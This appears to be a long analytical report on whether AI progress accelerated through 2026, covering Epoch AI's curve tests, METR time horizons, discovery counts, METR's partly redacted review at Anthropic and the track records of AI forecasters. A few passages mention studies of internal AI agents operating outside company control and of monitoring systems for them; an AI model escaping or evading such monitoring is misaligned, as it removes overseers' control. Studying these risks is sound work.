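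Some readers of the post thought the growth might be partly an illusion, because the 80% time horizon had risen rapidly for a while but returned to its earlier slope after OpenAI's o3 model. If the 50% horizon grows much faster than the 80% horizon, models may be getting better at long tasks that they still do unreliably, or the 50% estimate may be too high by chance.

### Epoch AI's test for a bend

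Anyone who looks for an acceleration after seeing the data will probably find one, because they can easily choose the start date that makes recent growth look steepest. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reduces this problem by testing how well different curves predict results the analysts had held back.

Epoch AI used four measures of ability. Three were METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems. Epoch AI also used its own Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks so that researchers can compare models from different years.

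The indices use a method from educational testing that jointly estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty. In the mathematics index, the chance of a correct answer is 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))), where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%.

This formula shows why a single benchmark is a poor guide to acceleration. Suppose every question on a test has a difficulty of 0 and a is 1. A model that improves from −3 to −2 raises its score from 5% to 12%. The same improvement from −0.5 to 0.5 raises it from 38% to 62%, and from 2 to 3 raises it from 88% to 95%. Progress on the test would seem to speed up and then slow down even if ability grew steadily. An index avoids much of this distortion because it relies on harder benchmarks as models reach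 the top scores on easier ones. It doesn't solve the problem that Lewis raised, since points on the index are equal steps only according to the formula.

Epoch AI then fitted eight curves to each measure. The slowest was a single straight line, and the fastest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a particular date. Another used two straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. For the ECI, the analysts first fitted the curves to data up to June 2024 and measured how far each curve's predictions were from the results of the next six months. They then added the next result, fitted the curves again and repeated the test until they ran out of data. A curve that fits random fluctuations in the earlier data will do badly on this test.

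The two-line curve predicted best overall on three of the four measures: the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models' scores made a one-off jump, then rose about two to three times as fast as those of other models. Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways, partly to avoid mistaking more frequent releases for faster progress, and its main conclusions held each time.

The test relies partly on hindsight, because the analysts included a curve that treats reasoning models separately. By April 2026 everyone knew these models had been important, but a forecaster in early 2024 could not have known to include such a curve. Even so, several smoothly accelerating curves also beat the single straight line, so the evidence for a bend doesn't depend on including that curve. It remains uncertain whether progress moved to a faster but steady rate or is still accelerating, and the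 two possibilities give very different forecasts for 2028.

WeirdML was the exception, as a single straight line fitted its data best. Epoch AI suggests this may be because the test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. The data also cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, which makes a bend hard to detect.

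Progress can be fast without accelerating. *WeirdML Time Horizons* converts the same test into time horizons and finds a steady doubling every 4.8 months, from 24 minutes for GPT-4 to about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. That is faster than METR's long-run trend, though slower than its recent one. METR's estimates for these two models were about 4 minutes and 12 hours, so a time horizon is hard to interpret without knowing which tasks it refers to.

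Epoch AI also doubts that its result applies to AI in general. The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where companies have deliberately worked to improve AI and a computer can check the answers. The measures also overlap, so they aren't three independent confirmations. Indices of this kind can also disagree about recent progress. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, compares the ECI with an index from Anthropic. His best guess is that they differ because Anthropic's includes more programming by agents, while mathematics has more influence at the top of the ECI.

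### Measuring models that pass almost everything

A test can locate a model's limit only if the model fails some of the tasks. If a model succeeds at more than half of even the longest tasks, its success curve crosses 50% somewhere beyond the data. Analysts then have to extend the curve, and a few lucky or unlucky results can move the crossing a long way. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached this stage by February 2026, when the estimate of its limit was 12 hours, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours. By April, Lee (2026) was warning in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's chart might soon be obsolete.

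The collection had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of them and estimated the times for the rest. Adding long tasks narrows the uncertainty. In the January revision, which added more of them, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times its central estimate to 2.3 times. But long tasks take a lot of work to create. Timing two experts on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would need 3,200 hours, or more than a year and a half for one full-time person. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's new collection has more long tasks but again relies mostly on estimated human times.

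Errors in estimates of how long tasks take people affect the length of the time horizon much more than its growth rate. If every estimate is twice the true time, every model's time horizon is also twice as long as it should be, but the growth rate is unchanged. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this by adding the uncertainty in these estimates to METR's analysis. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%.

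METR's figures would understate the real rate of growth if METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people. The times for those tasks would then be too short, which would make the horizons of recent models too short as well. ErnestScribbler couldn't check this without more data from METR.

The November results are another reason to trust the horizon's growth rate more than the absolute estimates. If the 12-hour estimate for February had been right and the horizon had doubled every 3.6 months, it would have reached nearly 70 hours by November, but the estimate from the new tasks was 27. Either the older estimate was too high, the new tasks are harder for their length, or both. On these numbers, the horizon at the end of the year will be close to the 24 hours Cotra forecast in January, not the 100 or more she expected in March.

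Cotra also questions whether the measure makes sense for very long tasks. Most projects that take a person-year consist of many shorter pieces, unlike fixing a small bug, which ten people can't usefully split up. An AI that can reliably do two weeks of work might therefore complete much larger projects by dividing them among copies of itself and keeping good records. She thinks this probably won't work fully, because planning the division can take months. But it could work for many software projects, and a model's time horizon would then become less and less informative about what a team of agents can do. One of her colleagues has proposed measuring instead how long a task would take a large human team.

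### Have discoveries become more frequent?

Counting new results avoids the problem of ceilings, since discoveries won't run out soon. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) examined public records in computer security, mathematics and the optimisation of algorithms. Its authors, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush, looked for faster growth from about January 2026, whether or not anyone had credited it to AI. They used AI agents to collect and analyse the data, and they warn that some mistakes probably remain.

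Security showed the sharpest change. The table gives the number of flaws disclosed in widely used software, with the 2026 figures scaled up to a full year in the last column:

| Software | Flaws in 2025 | Flaws in 2026 | Yearly rate compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by August 5 | 11 times |
| cURL | 9 | 36 by June 24 | 8 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by August 4 | 2.8 times |
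| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by August 11 | 2.5 times |

AI found at least 18 of the 39 flaws in OpenSSL, but only 1.3% of Microsoft's disclosures mention AI. Disclosures rose by 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, with a smaller increase among the more severe flaws. Flaws that attackers are known to have used rose by only 10%, though attacks often come long after a disclosure. These counts depend on how hard people look. In April Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of its Mythos Preview model for finding and fixing flaws, and a search that large would find more flaws even with a weaker model.

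In mathematics, METR found a probable but modest acceleration. Monthly combinatorics submissions to the main preprint server rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, but more papers don't necessarily mean more discoveries. Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, found no increase in the number of theorems, figures or tables per paper across several fields. Authors had become more productive since late 2022, but mostly because they had joined larger groups of co-authors.

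Lists of famous problems are a better guide to importance, but they are so short that years can pass without a solution. METR found that by August AI had helped solve three problems on the lists it examined, and called this weak evidence. By then, mathematicians had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in 26 years. Over the next 14 weeks, AI produced or helped produce solutions to two more, the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis. At the earlier rate, the chance of two solutions in 14 weeks would be about 1 in 19,000. That rate is uncertain because it rests on a single solution, but two solutions in 14 weeks would be unusual at any plausible rate.

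METR found no clear acceleration in any of seven long-running optimisation records, which was surprising because companies had announced many improvements by AI. The chess program Stockfish kept gaining about 50 rating points a year, and a commercial solver for planning problems became only 0.6% faster in 2025, after gains of 9–13% in each of the three previous years. An AI system from the company Hiverge cut the record time for CIFAR-10 training by about 23%, to roughly two seconds, the time Claude Fable later had to beat, but people had made similarly large improvements before.

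One of the seven records has since changed sharply. Multiplying two large n-by-n matrices takes about n^ω operations, and mathematicians have tried to lower ω since 1969. The six improvements after 2010 lowered it by a total of 0.0024, to 2.3713. In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated method that lowered it to 2.25, about 50 times the total drop from those six. Andreas Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that a second OpenAI paper, released on November 24, proves that no method can do better. A series that looks flat can therefore be a poor guide to the next few months, particularly if it moves only when someone has a new idea.

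METR suggests several possible reasons for the differences between fields, including spending on AI in each field, how well the problems suit AI, and how complete the records are. Secrecy may matter most for optimisation, because a company that finds a cheaper way to train models has good reason not to publish it, and Anthropic has limited how much its public Fable 5 model will help with developing frontier AI.

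### What released models can show

An outsider can be fairly confident that progress in programming and mathematics sped up around 2024. The speedup appears in both of METR's task sets and in Epoch AI's tests on held-out data. In other fields, few benchmarks cover enough model generations to show a change of pace. Faster progress on benchmarks also doesn't show how useful the models are at any given time. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that software project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written code that passes SWE-bench Verified's tests.

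Public data reveal a change of pace only after a long delay. OpenAI's first reasoning model came out in September 2024. In March 2025 METR mentioned a possible speed-up, but it had data on only six recent models. By August, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that progress that year had been about 50% faster than the historical rate. The larger estimates came in January 2026, and Epoch AI's statistical test followed in April, about a year and a half after the first reasoning model.

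A further speed-up would be just as hard to see. If the doubling time suddenly fell from 3.6 months to 1.8, the time horizon would quadruple instead of double over the next 3.6 months, so it would be only twice as long as on the old trend. The upper limit for Opus 4.5's time horizon was 2.3 times the central estimate, and the difference between the two trends would take more than four months to grow that large. For Opus 4.6 the upper limit was 5.5 times the estimate, a difference that would take almost nine months. Measuring several models would reveal the change sooner than measuring one, but only after companies had released them.

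## What only the companies can see

AI companies often use new models in their own research before releasing them, and some models they never release. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal model, known only as Model 2, that it had no plans to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A chart of released models omits models like this one and dates the others later than their first use inside the company. If the pace of progress has changed since the latest release, the companies already have some evidence of it that nobody else has.

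### What outsiders are missing

The scores of unreleased models are the most direct evidence that outsiders lack. They show how far the companies have got. Because a company releases only a few models a year, even two or three extra scores can change the apparent trend.

Outsiders also don't know how much computing power a company uses for training, or how it divides this between pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and reinforcement learning. A model can be better because the company used more computing power to train it or because its researchers found better methods. If a sudden improvement came from an unusually large training run, progress may soon return to its old pace, since no company can keep multiplying the computing power it uses.

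A third kind of secret data shows the effect of better methods more clearly. A new method that reaches the same ability with half the computing power is worth as much as doubling that power, and Anthropic has called such discoveries "compute multipliers". The rate at which a company finds them is probably the best single measure of whether its research has sped up. To tell whether AI caused the speed-up, one also needs to know how much more productive AI makes the researchers. Companies publish rough substitutes for this. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, for example, reports an eightfold increase in code per engineer but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

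Even a released model can do more inside a company than outside it, because the company can afford to run it on a far larger scale. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough estimate that AI companies use about 10,000 times as much computing on their models as ordinary users do. By one reader's account of OpenAI's figures, a researcher at the 90th percentile of use was spending $7,500 a day on AI by mid-August, twice as much as five weeks earlier. Few outside testers can spend that much on a single task. No public test would have revealed the Navier–Stokes solution, for example, which reportedly took up to 10,000 agents.

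Companies withhold this information mainly because their competitors could use it. Rivals could easily copy a better training method if they learned of it, and figures on how much computing a company used for each purpose would show them which kinds of training had been worth the money. Evidence that reveals more about why progress is fast would also be more useful to a competitor trying to speed up its own work.

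### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic let METR examine much of this information to find out whether the company's progress had sped up and how much of any change was due to AI. METR published the results on November 5 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, explain that the findings matter because most of what the public knows about AI comes from the companies themselves.

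METR's work ran from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. It also saw Anthropic's forecasts of how a future model would perform.

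METR alone controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests for data. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. METR relied instead on Anthropic's records of their scores. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and making models more capable. METR accepts no payment for such work, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

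Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate is for well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and results that someone can grade. METR was very uncertain, and said that 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace would not have surprised it.

Much of the evidence that METR could publish comes from AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny and Brinsa report these estimates:

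| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, plausibly 1.3 to 3 |
| Index, main analysis | 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Index, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index, models from all developers | 1.4 times |

At 1.9 times the earlier rate, Anthropic made nearly as much progress in one year as it previously would have in two. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 understates the real uncertainty because it covers only possible errors in each model's score. Changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed gives estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The index alone is therefore good evidence of some acceleration but weak evidence of its size.

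METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. One is that the index understates how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would make the company's later progress look faster than it was. The other is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, so adding their models could hide part of a real speed-up. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) lists both the 1.4 and the wider range among the report's limitations but still considers the central finding significant.

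METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the present acceleration, meaning the extra pace above the earlier rate. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, so AI by itself made progress about 1.7 times as fast. This factor led *AI 2027* to move its dates in November. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but much less confident about AI's share. So far, AI has mostly sped up work that people direct, and METR found that it could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

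### What the internal models add

The internal models matter most for deciding whether Anthropic's progress made a single jump or moved to a faster pace. According to dprkay's reading of METR's graph, AECI has been rising by about 29 points a year. If that is 1.9 times the earlier rate, the earlier rate was about 15. Suppose one unusually good model raised the score by 14 points at once, and progress then continued at 15 points a year. The total gain after one year would be 29 points, just as it would be at the faster pace. After two years it would be 44 points instead of 58.

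Mowshowitz writes that someone who looked only at public models could defend the first interpretation, in which Mythos was a single jump and the rate of progress was the same before and after it. The newer unreleased models don't fit this well, because they continue along the steeper line. Adding them also raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document to about 1.9. The change is small, but it makes a return to the old pace look much less likely.

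The evidence against a single jump still comes from only a few models. One reader, dprkay (2026), tested how much the result depends on them in *dprkay's Shortform* by redrawing METR's graph with different models included. Two of the internal models have the same dates as public ones and differ from them by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the recent pace. An outsider learns little from these two beyond what the public models already show. The later internal models matter more, and dprkay suspects that one of them, Model 4, belongs to the larger Mythos family.

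When dprkay allowed for both a jump at Mythos and a change of slope, the slope afterwards was 1.63 times the earlier one. Starting the faster trend ten weeks later, to give researchers time to use the new model, raised this to 1.69. dprkay thinks progress may have been about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and reached twice the old pace only recently. dprkay drew these lines after looking at the data, so they can't show that this account is right. But they do show that a jump and a lasting speed-up could both have happened, in which case the lasting speed-up would be less than 1.9 times the earlier pace.

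METR's estimates for public models are compatible with its findings at Anthropic, even though the time-horizon trend that Kinniment and colleagues reported showed no second speed-up in 2026. That trend follows the best public models from any company, so a company that was behind can speed up without changing it. The trend also excludes internal models that are ahead of the public ones. Together, the two results suggest less dramatic progress across the whole field than the Anthropic figure does alone.

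### Whether AI caused the speed-up

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist has developed this point into the best public objection to METR's explanation. An entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running collection of comments begun in 2024, separates the scores on Epoch AI's public index by company. OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and then stayed at the new rate. Anthropic's pace showed no such change that year but doubled in late 2025, which is visible without any internal data.

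Each company therefore sped up once. If reasoning models had doubled the field's pace and AI assistance had doubled it again, the best models should now be improving at four times the original rate, but they aren't. Nobody credited AI assistance for OpenAI's speed-up in 2024, because agents at the time were too weak. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's speed-up should have a different cause, when Anthropic could have gained the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later.

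METR accepts part of this. It thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began, and that AI had become the main cause by October 2026. This gradual change is plausible because the models became much more useful to researchers during that year. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, but that they now try far more ideas with AI. But Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR's reasons for believing AI is now the main cause are redacted, so nostalgebraist's objection has no full public answer.

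Some employees also gave other explanations. Two of the 11 researchers METR quoted mentioned hiring, and one of them considered it the biggest factor. Another favored a "non-AI factor" whose details are redacted in the published text. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much AI had contributed.

Future scores should help separate the two explanations. If Anthropic received a delayed benefit from reinforcement learning, its progress should settle at a steady rate, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If AI is doing more of the work with each new model, the pace is more likely to keep rising. The cause matters less for the narrower question of whether progress has sped up. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that people who doubt AI's contribution must still explain the faster progress, and should conclude that improving AI takes less research effort than they had believed.

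### A verdict without its grounds

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before METR published. It left METR's highest-level conclusions alone but redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it had cut confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the evidence METR could not discuss includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

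Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to speed up. That fear is reasonable for algorithmic methods, but outsiders cannot judge whether it justifies each redaction. METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal".

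The verdict is still informative because people who measure AI for a living saw much more evidence than the public has, and most of them thought AI was probably progressing at about twice the old rate. Anthropic did not choose that conclusion, and METR was free to disclose where its findings depended on redacted evidence. The published index estimate also supports this conclusion, so the verdict doesn't depend only on secret evidence.

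The redactions mostly prevent readers from narrowing the range. Someone who thinks 1.3 is more likely than 2, or who expects 3, can't find out which hidden fact ought to change their mind. Readers also can't check whether the guess of 80% follows from what METR saw. METR found no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding matters a great deal for forecasts, but readers have almost no way to test it because Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it as well.

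Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the hidden case for acceleration is stronger than the public one. That may be so, but METR also says that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain. Readers therefore shouldn't treat the redacted evidence as a second, stronger confirmation of the index. METR has already taken that evidence into account, and its overall range is still 1.3 to 3.

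### Two versions of the August risk report

A comparison METR made in a separate review shows how much of a company's private assessment can be missing from its public one. On August 14 Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models, covering the period up to July 15, and gave METR a private version. Both versions discussed whether AI had doubled the pace of the company's research. Anthropic's safety policy treats such a doubling as a warning sign.

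In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not doubled the pace. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) repeated that the company did not believe its research was moving twice as fast. According to Brinsa, the private version was less definite. It gave a central estimate of just below a factor of 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

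METR calculated that one of the main indicators in the private version corresponded to a speed-up of 1.97. It thought Anthropic would have informed readers better by describing the speed-up as about 2 rather than below 2. The public wording wasn't false, since it was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate. But readers of the public version could easily have imagined 1.3 or 1.5, and couldn't have known that the company considered a value above 2 plausible.

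In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought these models had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold. Outsiders learned this on November 5, which was 16 weeks after the date it applied to. If AI progress were twice as fast as before, those 16 weeks would bring about seven months of progress at the old rate.

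The public version did give some sign of the uncertainty. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", but with noticeably less conviction than before, partly because its best task-based tests had reached their ceiling. In May, the outside reviewer METR (2026) had concluded that Anthropic's previous report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion on this risk. METR objected in particular to Anthropic's use of a small staff survey, and to an argument that overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

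Anthropic's later statements were closer to METR's view. In the document it filed before selling shares to the public, the company said it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Under the policy, overall progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the cause must plausibly be AI rather than more computing. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

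This depends on which earlier period one chooses. METR compared the present pace with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, but acknowledges that Anthropic may have been unusually slow for part of that time. If so, the fastest sustained rate was higher than METR's baseline, and a pace of 1.9 times the baseline would fall further short of double that rate.

### Why doubling progress takes much more than doubling research speed

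A factor of 2 may sound modest, but Cotra argues that AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by far more than that. Her argument starts from effective compute, a measure of capability that combines the amount of computing with how well the company uses it:

E = A × C

Here C is training compute and A is the combined effect of all the compute multipliers. Because E is their product, its growth rate is the sum of theirs. Suppose C and A each used to contribute one unit of growth a year, for a total of two. To double the total to four while C still contributes only one, A must contribute three, so researchers have to improve their methods three times as fast. If methods had supplied two-thirds of the original growth, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

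Cotra gives the same range of 2.5 to 3 and widens it to 2 to 3, because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain. The next step is to ask what researchers need in order to find better methods. They need their own labour, L, and computing power for experiments, K. In the simple model she uses, both matter equally:

rate of discovery = L^½ × K^½

If K follows its old path, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so doubling the rate requires four times as much labour and tripling it requires nine times as much. To double overall progress, AI must therefore make researchers about four to nine times as fast, with no extra computing for experiments.

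The next table applies these two steps to other speeds in METR's range. It assumes that AI caused the whole speed-up.

| Overall progress compared with before | Researcher speed-up if methods supplied half of earlier growth | If methods supplied two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| 1.4 times | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 2 times | 9 | 6.3 |
| 3 times | 25 | 16 |

METR's range of 1.3 to 3 thus becomes a range of about 2 to 25 for the researchers' speed-up, so uncertainty about overall progress leads to much greater uncertainty about the researchers. The result also depends on the assumption that labour and experiments are equally important. If the exponent on labour were 0.3 instead of 0.5, researchers would have to be about 21 times as fast to find methods 2.5 times as fast. If it were 0.7, a speed-up of less than four times would be enough.

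Cotra then accounts for diminishing returns. Researchers find the easiest improvements first, so each new one takes more work. Hiring and growing amounts of computing made up for this at the old pace. When the pace doubles, the difficulty rises faster than hiring can offset, so AI's contribution has to keep growing to maintain the new speed. Cotra estimates that the necessary speed-up may be about 10 after several months, which she calls very uncertain. Her estimate is close to the 12 that staff reported in informal polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

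A speed-up of 10 in this sense is much more than having ten times as many employees. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines the speed-up as 4 if a company would find staff who use AI and staff who have no AI but do everything four times as fast, including thinking, writing and meetings, equally good. In April 2026 Redwood Research considered even a speed-up of 4 very unlikely for Anthropic.

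Someone who can't believe that AI has sped researchers up tenfold has reason to doubt that it has doubled overall progress, and to take hiring or reinforcement learning more seriously as causes of the faster progress. But trusting METR's estimate means having to accept that AI is already far more useful to researchers than most outsiders had assumed. Davidson accepts this, and writes that AI is already much better at AI research than he had realised.

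He also thinks METR's findings count against the common economic argument that a shortage of computing for experiments would cancel most of the benefit of faster researchers. If AI labour doubled the pace while computing grew as before, the strongest version of that argument is wrong. But a shortage could still appear later, when researchers have so many ideas that they spend most of their time waiting for computing time. Davidson adds that some methods may work only in very large training runs, which faster researchers can't replace.

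### Other companies

Outsiders know much less about the other companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access for a pilot exercise from February 16 to March 16, 2026. The exercise, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, examined the danger that AI agents inside a company might operate outside its control, not how fast the companies were progressing. METR and Redwood Research later spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents, but this also told the public little about the pace of progress.

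OpenAI has published some figures on its own research, including how often its agents finish tasks without help and how much its researchers spend on AI. These show heavy use, but estimating overall progress would also require the scores of its internal models and the amount of computing used to train them. OpenAI may have sped up as much as Anthropic in 2026, or it may have stayed on the fast trend it reached in 2024.

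METR's factor of 2 is therefore an estimate for one company, measured against that company's own past. It doesn't apply to the whole industry, especially since the estimate for all developers' models was 1.4. A similar study of OpenAI or Google would show whether Anthropic is exceptional, but it would need the company's consent. METR notes that its willingness to criticise Anthropic's redactions could affect its future access to companies.

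## How far to trust people who know more

METR's readers have to take much of its judgement about Anthropic on trust. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman studied the general problem of how a novice can reasonably choose between experts who disagree. He considered five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and similar appraisals, the experts' interests, and their past records.

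Goldman calls a statement esoteric for people who are in no position to check it, usually because they lack the training. Much of the evidence about the pace of AI is esoteric because companies keep it secret, so even a computer science professor outside those companies can't check it. This makes the first two tests harder to use than in an ordinary scientific dispute.

### What a novice can check

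A novice who can't follow an argument can still notice how well each side handles objections. If one expert answers every criticism and the other never manages to, the novice has some reason to trust the first. Outsiders can judge METR's public time horizons this way, which independent statisticians have reanalysed, but not METR's explanation of Anthropic's speed-up, because the reply to the main objection depends on redacted evidence.

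Agreement adds little if the experts all rely on the same source. Let H be the claim that progress has doubled, and suppose that experts X and Y both believe it. Goldman measures the strength of this evidence by how much more probable their agreement is if H is true than if it is false:

[P(X believes H, if H) / P(X believes H, if not H)] × [P(Y agrees with X, if H) / P(Y agrees with X, if not H)]

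If X would believe a claim 80% of the time when it is true and 40% of the time when it is false, learning that X believes it doubles the odds that it is true. If Y is equally accurate and uses separate evidence, learning that Y also believes it doubles the odds again, to four times the original. But if Y just repeats whatever X believes, Y's agreement adds nothing, however eminent Y is. A survey of thousands of AI researchers is therefore much weaker evidence than thousands of separate opinions, since most of the researchers learn about the best models from the same publications.

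Credentials are easy to look up, but they are often evidence of something other than forecasting ability. Publishing in a leading venue shows that someone can do research, and running a company shows that someone has access to its data. METR's standing comes partly from other informed bodies, since it works with the AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office.

| Group | What they know | Interest in the answer | Record on AI |
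|---|---|---|---|
| Company leaders | Internal data | Strong, in both directions | Somewhat too fast |
| Surveyed researchers | Published results and their own field | Modest | Decades too slow on mathematics |
| Superforecasters | Public information | Rewards for accuracy | Far too slow in 2022 |
| Outside evaluators | Some internal data | Need the companies' cooperation | Few forecasts to score |

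An outsider can really carry out only the last two tests, on interests and past records, and even those take some work.

### The record of company leaders

Goldman thought track records might be a novice's best evidence about which experts to trust, because a claim that only experts can judge today may become one that anybody can check later. For example, few people can work out whether an eclipse will be visible from Santa Fe on a particular day in 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to check.

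By this test, company leaders have done better than their reputation suggests. Todd found that over the 18 months to October 2026 they were almost the only group to predict faster progress than occurred, and they were only slightly off. Someone who took their "in six months" to mean "in six to 18 months" would have done well.

One of their best-known forecasts shows how hard it can be to score such a record. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he expected AI to be writing 90% of code in three to six months. Seven months later he told an interviewer that this was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that it applied to many teams but not uniformly. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* used his remarks and private conversations with staff to estimate that AI was writing about half of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared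 software. The estimate came closer to 90% only if it included scripts that people ran once and threw away.

Redwood Research thought Amodei's forecast would come true for Anthropic after 9 to 15 months, which fits Todd's rule. The forecast looks less accurate for all programmers. A blogger at Daring Fireball saved it for a year, expecting to laugh at it, but decided in *Claim Chowder* (2026) that it was more oversimplified than wrong.

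jessicata's *2025 in AI predictions* collects many other dated forecasts. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, adds two by Musk, and AI Forecast Ledger grades one by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The table includes forecasts by two companies as well as by individuals.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, April 2024 | AI smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025 | Missed |
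| Altman | AI agents join the workforce in 2025 | Graded as missed |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code in three to six months | Late |
| Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, 2025 | World-class AI mathematicians within a year | Roughly right |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Very small discoveries in 2026, more significant ones from 2028 | Too slow |
| Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, 2025 | AI that can act over unlimited periods by the end of 2026 | Very unlikely |
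| Anthropic, 2025 | Nobel-level ability in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027 | Not yet due |
| Musk, August 2026 | Superhuman ability at anything digital by the end of 2027 | Not yet due |

OpenAI's forecast was surprisingly cautious. The company expected only very small discoveries in 2026, but that September its own agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Musk's two forecasts better fit the public image of AI leaders. Marcus points out that Musk has in effect moved the same promise from 2025 to 2027, and says Musk never replied to his offers to bet a million dollars on either date.

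Most of the forecasts about 2025 that jessicata graded were too optimistic, though people who make bold short-term forecasts usually expect rapid progress. Grading forecasts as hits or misses also doesn't show how close they came. In 2024 Aidan McLau, who writes about AI on social media, gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025. This counts as a miss, but the Navier–Stokes solution came about eight months after his deadline. The AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 were wrong about much the same event by 28 years.

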